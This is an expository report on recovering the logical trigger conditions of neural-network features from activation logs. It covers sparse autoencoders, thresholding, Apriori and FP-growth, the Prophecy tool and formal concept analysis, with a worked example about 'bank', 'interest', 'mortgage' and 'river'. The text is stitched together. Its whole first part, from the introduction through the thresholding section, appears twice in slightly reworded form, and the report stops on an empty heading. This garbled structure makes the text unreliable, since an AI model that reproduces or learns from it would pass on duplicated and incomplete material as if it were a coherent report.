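# Mining the AND, OR and NOT conditions under which a model's internal features fire

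## Features, activation logs and what a trigger condition is

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. Some units in these layers produce high numbers only on particular kinds of input, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour from these internal workings, and much of their work is writing a short description of each unit. A description like "Arabic text" doesn't show how several conditions combine. A unit may fire only when two things appear together (AND), respond to either of two unrelated things (OR), or stay off whenever a third is present (NOT). A formula built from these operators can specify both when a unit fires and what stops it.

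Data miners have long worked on the similar problem of finding the combinations that matter in a large table of yes/no entries. Itemset mining counts how often entries occur together, and the textbook example is finding products that shoppers buy together. Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, orders all the combinations that a table distinguishes, from general to specific. This report is about whether either method can take a table of which units were active on which inputs and recover the condition under which one chosen unit fires. The choices made in building that table limit what any method can find in it.

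### Features and sparse autoencoders

Such a unit is usually called a feature, but the word has several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists objects called features, ranging from single neurons to the nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork behind some behaviour). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reserves the word for a representation that matches a human concept, and expects that turning the feature up or down will change the matching behaviour. Here it is more useful to define a feature loosely, as an internal unit whose activation someone reads as a signal. The aim is to find out what the feature responds to, so the definition should not require a known concept in advance.

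The simplest candidate for a feature is a neuron, one of the numbers in a layer. Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network has more things to represent than neurons, so it spreads them over overlapping combinations of neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tried to undo superposition in two small language models. The features they extracted scored as more interpretable than neurons in a test where one language model describes a feature and then predicts its activations from the description. The advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly disappeared by the last.

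A sparse autoencoder is a small network. It takes the list of activations x at one place in the model, computes a much longer list f = σ(Wx + b), and tries to rebuild x by adding up one stored direction for each nonzero entry of f. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many active entries, so any one input uses only a few directions from a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, call the learned entries "latents" to distinguish them from whatever true features the model may have. Below, "feature" means either a latent or a neuron.

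The function σ determines which latents are on. ReLU, the oldest choice, replaces negative numbers with zero. TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a positive threshold, learned separately for each latent. McDougall and colleagues used JumpReLU for Google's Gemma 3 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) audited feature descriptions in a typical setup with 16,384 latents per layer, of which 10 to 20 are active at a time.

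Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position* that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines at detecting a concept the researcher had specified beforehand, and that Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave them lower priority. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are still good at finding concepts nobody had thought to specify. Recovering an unknown trigger condition looks like a task of this second kind, so sparse autoencoders may help, but only if the dictionary contains the pieces from which the condition is built.

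### Making the log

An activation log is a table with a row for each input and a column for each feature. To make one, a researcher runs the model on a chosen set of inputs, records the activation of every feature, and writes 1 where the activation exceeds a chosen threshold and 0 elsewhere. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat the output of a sparse autoencoder as such a table and take a feature's meaning to be the set of rows in which it is on. Their test on a language model used 168,964 tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads. Larger logs are common. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, collected activations over 10 million tokens.

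A row can stand for one token or for a whole text. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on sparse autoencoders that the Qwen team released for its own language models, uses both. To compare benchmarks, the team recorded the features active at the last token of each question. To detect toxic text, they counted a feature as on if its activation exceeded zero anywhere in the text. Under this second convention, an AND of two features means only that both fired somewhere in the same text, and they may have fired forty words apart, in either order.

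One column holds the target feature, whose trigger condition the researcher wants to find. The condition is a statement about items, which are on/off properties of a row. Items come from three main sources: the input itself (such as whether the token is an apostrophe or the text contains a given word), features in earlier layers, and features at earlier positions in the text. The features must come from earlier layers or positions because information in these models passes from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. A feature from a higher layer may track the target perfectly because the target causes it. Cunningham and colleagues searched the preceding layers for the causes of a feature that predicts a closing parenthesis.

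Words make readable items, but the model may not compute with units that neat. Latents are closer to its computation, but a formula over latents is only as clear as the latents themselves, and there are many of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 425,984 in Gemma 2 2B, using one dictionary of 16,384 latents for each of the 26 layers. If each latent at each of the ten preceding tokens is a separate item, the table needs more than four million columns.

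### What thresholding discards

Recording a feature as 1 or 0 discards how strongly it fired. Sometimes this loses very little information. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code with nearly all their weights set to zero, so that people could trace the remaining connections by hand. When they forced every unit in the relevant circuits to take one of two values, the circuits could still do many of the tasks. Some units did not seem to fit two values, however. One takes three distinct values, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, so any single threshold merges two of them. If flat and nested lists are both recorded as 1, that unit's column in the log cannot explain why a later unit responds only to nested lists.

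Weak activations cause a different problem. Quirke and colleagues describe a feature that fires inside Python docstrings in the top 70% of its activation range, and in many kinds of contexts below that. A threshold of zero counts both kinds of activation as firing. Raising the threshold gives cleaner labels but fewer examples to learn from, and I know of no rule for choosing it.

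## Features, activation logs and what a trigger condition is

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each number is the output of a unit, and a unit fires when its number rises. Some units fire only on particular kinds of input, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour from these internal workings, and much of their effort goes into writing a short description of each unit. A description like "Arabic text" leaves out any structure in the condition that makes the unit fire. A unit may fire only when two things appear together, fire when either of two unrelated things appears, or stay off whenever a third is present. Logicians write these conditions with AND, OR and NOT, and a formula built from them can state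 both when a unit fires and what stops it.

Data miners have long worked on a similar problem, finding the combinations that matter in a large table of yes/no entries. Itemset mining counts which entries occur together; the textbook example is finding products that shoppers buy together. Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, takes all the combinations that a table distinguishes and orders them from general to specific. The open question is whether either can recover the condition under which a chosen unit fires from a table of which units were active on which inputs. How researchers build that table limits what any method can find in it.

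### Features and sparse autoencoders

Such a unit is usually called a feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several different objects that go by that name, from single neurons to the nodes of a circuit, meaning a subnetwork behind some behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reserves the term for a representation that matches a human concept, and expects that turning the feature up or down will change the matching behaviour. Here it is more useful to define a feature loosely, as an internal unit whose activation someone reads as a signal. The aim is to find out what the feature responds to, so the definition shouldn't require a known concept in advance.

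The simplest candidate for a feature is a neuron, one of the numbers in a layer. Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network with more things to represent than neurons spreads them over overlapping combinations of neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tried to undo superposition in two small language models. The features they extracted scored as more interpretable than neurons on a test in which a language model describes a feature and then predicts its activations from the description. The advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly disappeared by the last.

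A sparse autoencoder is a small network. It takes the list of activations x at one place in the model, computes a much longer list f = σ(Wx + b), then approximates x by adding up one stored direction for each nonzero entry of f. Training rewards an accurate approximation and keeps the number of nonzero entries low. The stored directions form a large dictionary, and any one input uses only a few of them. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls the learned entries "latents" to distinguish them from whatever true features the model may have. Below, "feature" means either a latent or a neuron.

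The function σ determines which latents are on. ReLU, used in the early work, replaces negative numbers with zero. TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it passes a positive threshold, learned separately for each latent. McDougall and colleagues mostly used JumpReLU for Google's Gemma 3 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) audits feature descriptions in a setup with 16,384 latents per layer, of which 10 to 20 are active at a time.

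Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position* that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines at detecting concepts researchers had specified beforehand, and that Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave them lower priority. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are still good at finding concepts nobody had thought to specify. Recovering an unknown trigger condition looks like a task of that kind, so they may help, but only if the dictionary contains the pieces that make up the condition.

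### Making the log

An activation log is a table with a row for each input and a column for each feature. To make one, a researcher runs the model on a set of inputs, records each feature's activation, and writes 1 where it exceeds a chosen threshold and 0 elsewhere. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat the output of a sparse autoencoder as such a table and equate what a feature has learned with the set of inputs that activate it. Their test on a language model used 168,964 tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) collected a much larger log in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, with activations on 10 million tokens.

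A row can stand for one token or for a whole text. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on sparse autoencoders that the Qwen team released for its own language models, uses both. To compare benchmarks, the team recorded the features active at the last token of each question. To detect toxic text, they counted a feature as on if its activation exceeded zero anywhere in the text. Using whole-text rows changes what AND means, because two features that are on in the same row may have fired forty words apart, in either order.

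One column holds the target feature, the one whose condition the researcher wants. The condition is a statement about items, which are on/off properties of a row. Some items describe the input itself, such as whether the token is an apostrophe or whether the text contains a given word. Items can also be features from earlier layers or from earlier positions in the text. They have to be earlier because information in these models passes from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. A feature from a higher layer may track the target perfectly because it is an effect of the target. Cunningham and colleagues searched the preceding layers for the causes of a feature that predicts a closing parenthesis.

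Words make readable items, but the model may not compute with units that clear. Latents are closer to its computation, but a formula over latents is only as clear as the latents themselves, and there are many of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 425,984 latents for Gemma 2 2B, with one dictionary of 16,384 for each of the 26 layers. If each latent at each of the ten preceding tokens is a separate item, the table needs more than four million columns.

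### What thresholding discards

Recording a feature as 1 or 0 discards how strongly it fired. Sometimes this loses little useful information. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code with nearly all their weights set to zero, so that people could trace the remaining connections by hand. They then forced every unit in the relevant circuits to take one of two values, and the circuits could often still do their tasks. Some units did not fit this scheme, including one that takes three distinct values, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. Any single threshold merges two of the three. If flat and nested lists are both recorded as 1, that unit's column in the log can't explain why a later unit responds only to nested lists.

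Weak activations cause a different problem. Quirke and colleagues describe a feature that fires inside Python docstrings over the top 70% of its activation range, but in all sorts of contexts below that. A threshold of zero records the strong and weak activations together in one column. Raising the threshold makes the column cleaner but leaves fewer active rows to learn from, so choosing the threshold is a judgement call.

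One partial remedy is to make several items out of one number. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) gives a rule of this type, learned from a table of measurements, that requires the first measurement to be above −269.8 but not above 186.8, and the second not to be above 58.7. Two cuts on the same number describe a range, but they require more columns.

Another approach is to train the autoencoder with latents that can only be 0 or 1, so there is no activation strength to discard. When Quirke and colleagues did this, the average feature became easier to interpret, but the rebuilt activations became less accurate. Some latents also began to fire on more than half of all tokens for no discernible reason. The researchers suspect that these latents had taken on information previously carried by weak activations. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large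 Language Models* (2025) used a different training objective and found no significant loss of accuracy compared with ordinary autoencoders, so the loss may depend on the training. Neither experiment covers the usual case of training an ordinary autoencoder and thresholding it afterwards.

A 0 is ambiguous too. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) ran short sentences such as "This is a shovel" through several language models, then added adjectives ("yellow shovel") and compared the latents active on the noun. Typically 20% to 60% of the original latents became inactive, although the noun still named the same kind of object. In the smallest model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers were now close to zero on the noun. Few were strongly negative, as they would be if something were suppressing them. With a TopK autoencoder, a latent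 can even become inactive just because others have larger values, which Zhang and colleagues call rank interference. The log shows a 0 in all of these cases, and a rule that ends in "and not yellow" would fit any of them.

### Trigger conditions as formulas

A trigger condition is a logical formula over items that specifies when the target feature fires. Its standard form is disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of ANDs in which any item may be negated. *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026) represents DNF as a small network. The inputs are the items and their negations, each node in the middle layer is an AND over some of them, and one output node takes the OR of those nodes.

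DNF can express any on/off function of the items. Unless two rows with identical items have different target values, a formula that lists every active row fits the log perfectly, but it explains nothing. A good fit is therefore informative only when the formula is short. Short formulas can do surprisingly well. The toxicity detector in *Qwen-Scope* is just an OR over at most ten features, chosen because they fire more often on toxic text than on clean text. On held-out English texts, its best F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, exceeded 0.90 in both models tested. However, the target there was a human label, not a feature of the model.

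Nobody knows the true condition in a real model, so we can't check a recovered formula against it. Researchers use artificial data instead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), for example, generates activations from known features and scores autoencoders on how well they find those features. The log below is a tiny artificial example based on the same idea.

Suppose that each row is a short passage of text and that the target T is a feature that seems to have something to do with lending. There are four items, each the presence of a word: A is "bank", B is "interest", C is "mortgage" and D is "river". By construction, T fires exactly when

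(A ∧ B ∧ ¬D) ∨ C

where ∧ means AND, ∨ means OR and ¬ means NOT. "Bank" and "interest" together switch T on, unless "river" is also there, as in a walking guide to places of interest along the bank. "Mortgage" is enough by itself. The log has 1,000 rows.

| Words in the passage | Items on | Rows | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| none of the four | none | 600 | off |
| "bank" | A | 100 | off |
| "interest" | B | 100 | off |
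| "bank", "interest" | A, B | 60 | on |
| "bank", "interest", "river" | A, B, D | 20 | off |
| "mortgage" | C | 40 | on |
| "river" | D | 80 | off |

T fires in 60 + 40 = 100 rows.

A condition is sufficient if T fires whenever it holds, and necessary if T never fires without it. "Mortgage" is sufficient because T fires in all 40 of its rows, but it is not necessary because T also fires in 60 others. "Bank or mortgage" is necessary because every active row contains one of the two words, but it is not sufficient because T is off in all 100 passages that contain "bank" alone. A full trigger condition must be both necessary and sufficient, and each AND inside its DNF is sufficient by itself. Real features rarely have conditions this exact. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that responds mostly to apostrophes, with other punctuation among its weaker activations, but it does not fire on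 apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't", which have their own features. An apostrophe is nearly necessary for that feature to fire strongly, but far from sufficient. Mining methods therefore use measures of degree, such as support (how many rows a combination covers) and confidence (how often the target fires in those rows).

A formula that is right in every row describes only the log, not the mechanism that produced it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) uses "mechanism" for the internal representations and computations that explain a network's behaviour. T could be a single weighted sum that adds 1 for "bank", 1 for "interest" and 3 for "mortgage", subtracts 1 for "river", and fires above 1.5. T could also take its input from two earlier features and fire when either does, with one detecting "bank" with "interest" and without "river", and the other detecting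 "mortgage". Both versions produce the same table, so telling them apart requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change inside the model.

The list-tracking circuit that Gao and colleagues studied averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. From this, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and that the model would then close the list wrongly, which it did. In a log of short lists, every row would have fit a simpler condition, "inside a nested list".

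The constructed log is far easier to mine than any log from a real model, because it has only four items, no noise and a short formula that is certain to exist. Four items allow sixteen combinations, but only seven occur in the log. Real logs also have missing combinations, on a much larger scale. How much of the planted formula could someone recover from these 1,000 rows alone?

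## Conjunctions: frequent itemsets and association rules

Counting recovers most of it. The simplest part of a trigger condition is a conjunction, a set of items that must all be present. The standard definitions for counting conjunctions come from Agrawal and Srikant (1994), in *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules*. The support of an itemset X is the number, or share, of rows that contain every item in X. An association rule X → T states that rows containing X tend to contain T as well, and its confidence is how often that is right:

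confidence(X → T) = support(X ∪ {T}) / support(X)

The numerator counts the rows that contain T and everything in X. Confidence can mislead when the target is common. If T fires in 90% of rows, a rule that has nothing to do with T is still right about 90% of the time. Lift corrects for this by dividing by T's overall frequency, where N is the number of rows:

lift(X → T) = confidence(X → T) / (support(T) / N)

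Lift is a rule's confidence divided by the rate at which T fires, so a lift of 1 means X carries no information about T. For a single target that rate is constant, so lift and confidence rank the rules in the same order. Lift matters when comparing rules for targets that fire at different rates.

In the constructed log T fires in 100 of 1,000 rows, so each lift is the confidence divided by 0.1.

| Rule | Rows where the condition holds | Of these, T on | Confidence | Lift | Share of T's firings covered |
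|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → T ("bank") | 180 | 60 | 33% | 3.3 | 60% |
| {A, B} → T ("bank", "interest") | 80 | 60 | 75% | 7.5 | 60% |
| C → T ("mortgage") | 40 | 40 | 100% | 10 | 40% |

Adding "interest" to "bank" shows how an AND condition appears in a log. The larger itemset keeps all 60 firings and removes 100 rows in which T was off. Confidence reaches only 75% because T is also off in the 20 remaining passages that contain "river", and an itemset cannot require an item to be absent.

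### Finding the itemsets

The four words and T make five columns, which allow 31 itemsets, few enough to count. Each further column roughly doubles the number, so a practical algorithm has to skip most of them. Agrawal and Srikant's Apriori algorithm relies on the fact that adding an item never raises support. Every row with "bank", "interest" and "river" also has "bank" and "interest", so the triple can't be more common than the pair. If an itemset's support is below a chosen minimum, Apriori can ignore every larger itemset that contains it.

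With a minimum support of 20 rows, Apriori processes the constructed log like this:

1. It counts single items. A and B each hold in 180 rows, D and T in 100, and C in 40, so all five pass.
2. It joins them into ten pairs and counts those. {A, B} holds in 80 rows, {A, T} and {B, T} in 60, {C, T} in 40, and {A, D} and {B, D} in 20. The other four pairs never occur.
3. It joins surviving pairs that share their first item, which gives {A, B, D}, {A, B, T}, {A, D, T} and {B, D, T}. Before counting, it prunes any triple that contains a failed pair. The last two contain {D, T}, so they go. The others hold in 20 and 60 rows.
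4. It joins the two surviving triples into {A, B, D, T}, prunes that too because it contains {D, T}, and stops.

Apriori counts 17 itemsets instead of 31. A separate step then turns the frequent itemsets into rules by computing each rule's confidence. We can't prune by confidence, because adding an item can raise or lower it. Adding "interest" to "bank" raises it from 33% to 75%, and adding "river" as well lowers it to zero.

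The minimum support has to suit the target. If it is 5% of all rows, or 50 rows, "mortgage" fails in the first pass because it appears in only 40, and the miner misses the only rule that is never wrong. A better choice is to count support only in the 100 rows where T is on and keep any itemset found in at least 20% of them. "Bank", "interest", the pair and "mortgage" all pass. Confidence still has to be computed from the full log, since every rule would have 100% confidence in rows where T is always on. Karabulut, Groth and Degeler (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Association Rule Mining from Tabular Data*, describe a similar restriction, mining only rules about items of interest, as a common remedy when a miner returns too many rules.

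A threshold of this kind is nearly essential for sparse autoencoders. If 10 to 20 of 16,384 latents are active on each token, the average latent is active on roughly one token in a thousand. A minimum support of 5% of all rows would then remove nearly every column, probably including the target.

Apriori rereads the log for every itemset size, and at low thresholds it can generate an enormous number of candidates. Han, Pei and Yin, in *Mining Frequent Patterns without Candidate Generation*, proposed FP-growth, which reads the log only twice. On the first reading, it finds the frequent items. On the second, it writes each row into a tree as a path of its frequent items, usually with the most common first, so that rows with the same beginning share a branch and add to its counts. To find the itemsets that include T, the algorithm collects the paths leading to T, treats them as a small log and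 repeats the procedure on it. If T comes last in the order, the constructed log gives one path with "bank" and "interest" and a count of 60, and another with "mortgage" and a count of 40. Han and colleagues found FP-growth about ten times faster than Apriori on large logs. Both algorithms return the same itemsets and therefore lead to the same rules.

Many of those itemsets are redundant. For example, {A, T}, {B, T} and {A, B, T} hold in the same 60 rows. An itemset is closed if every larger itemset containing it has lower support, so of these three, only {A, B, T} is closed. Pasquier, Bastide and colleagues (1999), in *Discovering frequent closed itemsets for association rules*, showed that finding all frequent itemsets reduces to finding the closed ones, because any other itemset has the same support as the smallest closed itemset containing it. Pei, Han and Mao then adapted the FP-growth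 tree to search for closed itemsets directly.

### Two ANDs that may not be there

A closed itemset includes every item that always accompanies its other items, whether or not the target depends on it. Suppose the 200 passages with only one of "bank" and "interest" had contained neither word. "Bank", "interest" and the pair would then hold in the same 80 rows, and each would predict T with 75% confidence and a lift of 7.5. A closed-itemset miner would report the pair, which looks like an AND, but the feature might respond to "bank" and ignore "interest". No statistic computed from these columns could show which condition the feature responds to, because all three hold in exactly the same rows. Ordinary text has many such pairs; for example, "Hong" rarely appears without "Kong". To tell the conditions apart, one can write passages that contain one word without the other, run the model on them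 and add the results to the log.

The other case is a graded feature, where each item adds some evidence and the AND appears only when a researcher applies a threshold. The constructed log could have come from a weighted sum, with weights of 1 each for "bank" and "interest", 3 for "mortgage" and −1 for "river". The condition in the log would then depend on the threshold the researcher chose.

| T counts as on above | Rows with T on | Condition that fits the log | Confidence of A → T |
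|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 320 | A ∨ B ∨ C | 100% |
| 1.5 | 100 | (A ∧ B ∧ ¬D) ∨ C | 33% |
| 2.5 | 40 | C | 0% |

All three rows of the table are for the same feature, but one joins "bank" and "interest" with OR, another joins them with AND, and the third includes neither word.

The raw activations allow a check. Leave out passages with "river" or "mortgage", and average the activation over those with both words, with each word alone and with neither. Then compute

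(both) − ("bank" only) − ("interest" only) + (neither)

For the weighted sum this is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so each word contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present. A feature that gives 2 for the pair and 0 otherwise scores 2. In a sparse autoencoder, the values have to be measured before the function σ that decides which latents are on, because a JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.5 would itself turn 0, 1, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0, 2. I'd still call the result an AND, at least for anything that reads the latent's output. But if the researcher chose the threshold, the AND may be an artefact of the log.

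### Prophecy: conjunctions of neurons

Prophecy (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) is a tool that extracts conjunctions from real networks. Its target is normally a property of the output, such as "the network classifies this image as a 5". Each rule's condition is an AND over neurons in one layer, each of which must be on or off, or above or below some value. Because "off" is allowed, the rules can include absences, which plain itemsets can't. Users can also supply their own labels, so in principle the target could be an internal feature.

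Prophecy finds rules with a decision tree instead of an itemset miner. It runs the network on a dataset, records the layer's activations for each input as a row, and labels the row by whether the output has the property. The tree then splits the rows on one neuron at a time, using the condition that best separates the labels, and each path from root to leaf is a conjunction. Prophecy keeps the paths whose training rows all have the same label, which is equivalent to requiring 100% confidence. It then measures their precision, which is the same as confidence, and their recall, the share of the target's cases that the rule covers, on held-out data. Building a tree takes much less computation than building a full list of itemsets, but a tree can miss a combination whose parts are uninformative individually.

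A rule can hold on every available example and still fail on an untested input. Prophecy therefore checks the rule with the highest support using Marabou, a solver that analyzes the network's arithmetic. Prophecy first records the range of every input value and every neuron in the layer over the training examples that satisfy the rule. Marabou then searches within those ranges for an input that the network would put in another class. If it proves that none exists, the rule holds throughout those ranges. If it finds one or runs out of time, Prophecy narrows the ranges, first to the neuron values of one training example and then to that example's input as well, at which point the proof always succeeds but covers only that input.

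On a small network that reads handwritten digits, a 12-condition rule for the digit 5 covered 4,332 training images. It made no errors on held-out images and had 78% recall, and Marabou proved it in 15 seconds. A rule for the digit 2 with 15 on/off conditions had 95% precision but only 18% recall. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out confusion with six of the nine other digits and timed out on the rest.

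The method dates from *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019), whose main case study was a drone collision-avoidance network with six layers of 50 neurons. One conjunction in the fifth layer implied the advice "clear of conflict" and covered about 109,000 of 384,221 inputs. To prove the implication, the researchers had to strengthen the conjunction by constraining 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. A condition that long is hard to read as an explanation, but it was useful for verification. Checking a safety property took 31 minutes directly, but 7 minutes when the researchers split the proof into two steps, one up to the fifth layer and one from there to the output.

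The 2019 paper also works in the opposite direction, starting from the complete on/off pattern of one input and dropping neurons as long as a solver can still prove the result. On a small digit network, the resulting patterns covered from 1 to 3,904 of the 60,000 training images, so a guaranteed rule may describe little more than the example it started from.

Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, adapted Prophecy to replicate a variant that targets properties labelled by people, such as whether a digit contains a circle. They kept the single best conjunction for each property. On handwritten digits, these conjunctions averaged 99.6% precision, 60% recall and 23 conditions. On images of lymphoma tissue, they averaged 99.4% precision, 46% recall and 14 conditions, although the tissue labels were a network's confident classifications, which probably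 made the task easier. Recall depended heavily on the property. The rule for the digit 0 covered 86% of its cases, but the rule for "circle", which includes 0, 6, 8 and 9, covered only 30%, so a single conjunction with near-perfect precision can still miss most cases of a property that takes several forms.

Precision was not high for every network. Formica and colleagues report that in the original study of this variant, rules for runway images averaged 3.5 conditions and 77% precision, and one rule that was perfect in training had 0% precision in testing.

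The case study closest to a language model used CLIP, which matches images with captions. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman looked for rules that predict whether CLIP correctly classifies a picture as a car or a truck, using 263,168 activations per image from one layer. A six-condition rule for correct classifications had 100% precision in training and 67% in testing. They see potential in these rules, but the lift on test images is close to 1. Their percentages imply a test set of 100 correctly and 49 wrongly classified images, so 67% of the test images were correct anyway and the rule's lift is 1.0. The rule for errors reached 36% precision where 33% of the images were errors, a lift of 1.1. The decision tree that produced the rules had only 348 training images and more than a quarter of a million activations to split on, so it can easily find a path that fits perfectly by chance.

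## Concept lattices: every combination the log distinguishes

A list of frequent itemsets doesn't show how the itemsets relate to one another. In the constructed log, {A, B} ("bank" and "interest") holds in 80 rows, {A, B, T} in 60 of those and {A, B, D} in the other 20. An itemset miner reports the three counts separately, so the reader has to notice that the last two itemsets divide the rows of the first between them. Formal concept analysis, which Rudolf Wille introduced in the early 1980s, arranges itemsets so that these relations are visible.

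### From a table to a lattice

The input is a formal context, which consists of a set of objects, a set of attributes and a record of which objects have which attributes. An activation log is already a formal context, with rows as objects and items as attributes. Ignatov (2017), in *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval*, builds the rest of the theory on two derivation maps, one from rows to items and one from items to rows. Both have a prime as their symbol. For a set of rows R and an itemset X:

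R′ = the items that hold in every row of R

X′ = the rows in which every item of X holds

The support of X is the number of rows in X′. Applying one map after the other gives the closure X″, which contains every item shared by all rows that contain X. For "mortgage", {C}′ is the set of 40 mortgage passages. T fires in all of them, so {C}″ = {C, T}. An itemset is closed if it equals its closure, so {C, T} is closed and {C} is not.

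A formal concept is a pair (R, X) in which R′ = X and X′ = R. The rows R are its extent and the items X are its intent. In the table, a concept is a block of ones, possibly after reordering rows and columns, that can't grow by another row or column without including a zero.

The intents are exactly the closed itemsets of the previous section. If adding an outside item to X did not lower its support, that item would hold in every row of X′. It would then belong to X″, so X would not equal its closure. In the constructed log, 14 itemsets (counting the empty one) occur in at least one row, and nine closed itemsets represent them all.

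One concept is below another, meaning more specific, if its extent lies inside the other's, in which case its intent is larger. Any two concepts have a most general concept below both, whose extent is the overlap of their extents, and a most specific concept above both, whose intent is the overlap of their intents. An ordered set with these two properties is a lattice, so the concepts of any table form one.

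An implication X → Y holds if every row that contains X also contains Y, or equivalently if Y is part of X″. It is an association rule with 100% confidence and no minimum support.

### The ten concepts of the constructed log

With T as a fifth item, the constructed log has ten formal concepts.

| Intent | Rows in extent | Concepts directly below |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | {A}, {B}, {D}, {T} |
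| {A} "bank" | 180 | {A, B} |
| {B} "interest" | 180 | {A, B} |
| {D} "river" | 100 | {A, B, D} |
| {T} | 100 | {A, B, T}, {C, T} |
| {A, B} | 80 | {A, B, T}, {A, B, D} |
| {A, B, T} | 60 | {A, B, C, D, T} |
| {C, T} | 40 | {A, B, C, D, T} |
| {A, B, D} | 20 | {A, B, C, D, T} |
| {A, B, C, D, T} | 0 | none |

Every concept that contains C ("mortgage") also contains T, so C → T is an exact implication. {A, B} is a concept without T, so "bank" and "interest" together do not imply T. The counterexamples, which have A and B but not T, form their own concept, {A, B, D}, directly below {A, B} and next to {A, B, T}.

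Many implications follow from others, and the Duquenne-Guigues base is the standard smallest set that generates the rest. For this log it has seven implications, of which only C → T has T in its conclusion. Four others, such as {A, D} → B, mean that any row with T or "river" contains either both "bank" and "interest" or neither. The last two hold only because no row meets their condition. One of them, {D, T} → {A, B, C}, holds because "river" and T never occur together.

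An implication can therefore be an accident of the sample. {A, D} → B holds because the sample has no passage with "bank" and "river" but without "interest", although such passages are easy to write. Attribute exploration, a branch of formal concept analysis, handles this by proposing implications to an expert, who accepts each one or supplies a counterexample. With a language model, we can write the missing passage and run the model on it instead of asking an expert.

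The lattice can also represent rules with exceptions, or "partial implications", which Ignatov credits Michael Luxenburger with introducing several years before the Apriori algorithm. Only the confidences between neighbouring concepts need to be stored, because multiplying them along a path gives the confidence between concepts further apart. The confidence from {A} to {A, B} is 80/180, or 44%, and from {A, B} to {A, B, T} it is 60/80, or 75%. Their product is 33%, the confidence of A → T in the earlier table of rules. A list of itemsets contains the same numbers, but the lattice shows which ones to combine. "Bank" is a poor predictor of T mainly because "interest" is usually missing, and to a smaller extent because "river" is sometimes present.

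### One missing activation

Exact concepts are fragile because their definitions use the word "every". Suppose T's activation falls just below the threshold in one of the 40 mortgage passages, so the log has a 0 there. Then {C} becomes a closed itemset, the lattice grows to eleven concepts, and C → T is no longer an implication, even though its confidence has fallen only from 100% to 97.5%.

More data makes the problem worse. If each 1 in the original log had an independent 1% chance of turning into a 0, C → T would still hold exactly about two times in three. With 4,000 mortgage passages instead of 40, it would almost never hold exactly, although its confidence would stay near 99%. Missing entries also create new concepts, because the altered rows can overlap with other rows in new ways. Most of the concepts in a lattice built from a noisy log may therefore exist only because of noise.

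One remedy is to accept blocks that are nearly full. Ignatov describes a version that starts from a 1 in row g and column m of the table, and takes all the rows that contain m and all the items in g. The block's density is the share of its entries that are 1, and a block with density 1 is a formal concept. After the lost activation in the example, the block for "mortgage" has 40 rows and two columns, and 79 of its 80 entries are 1, so a minimum density of 95% would keep it. A table has at most one such block for each 1, whereas the number of concepts can grow exponentially. However, making a block larger can raise or lower its density, so a miner can't discard whole families of candidates as Apriori does with support.

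### Monkey neurons and image networks

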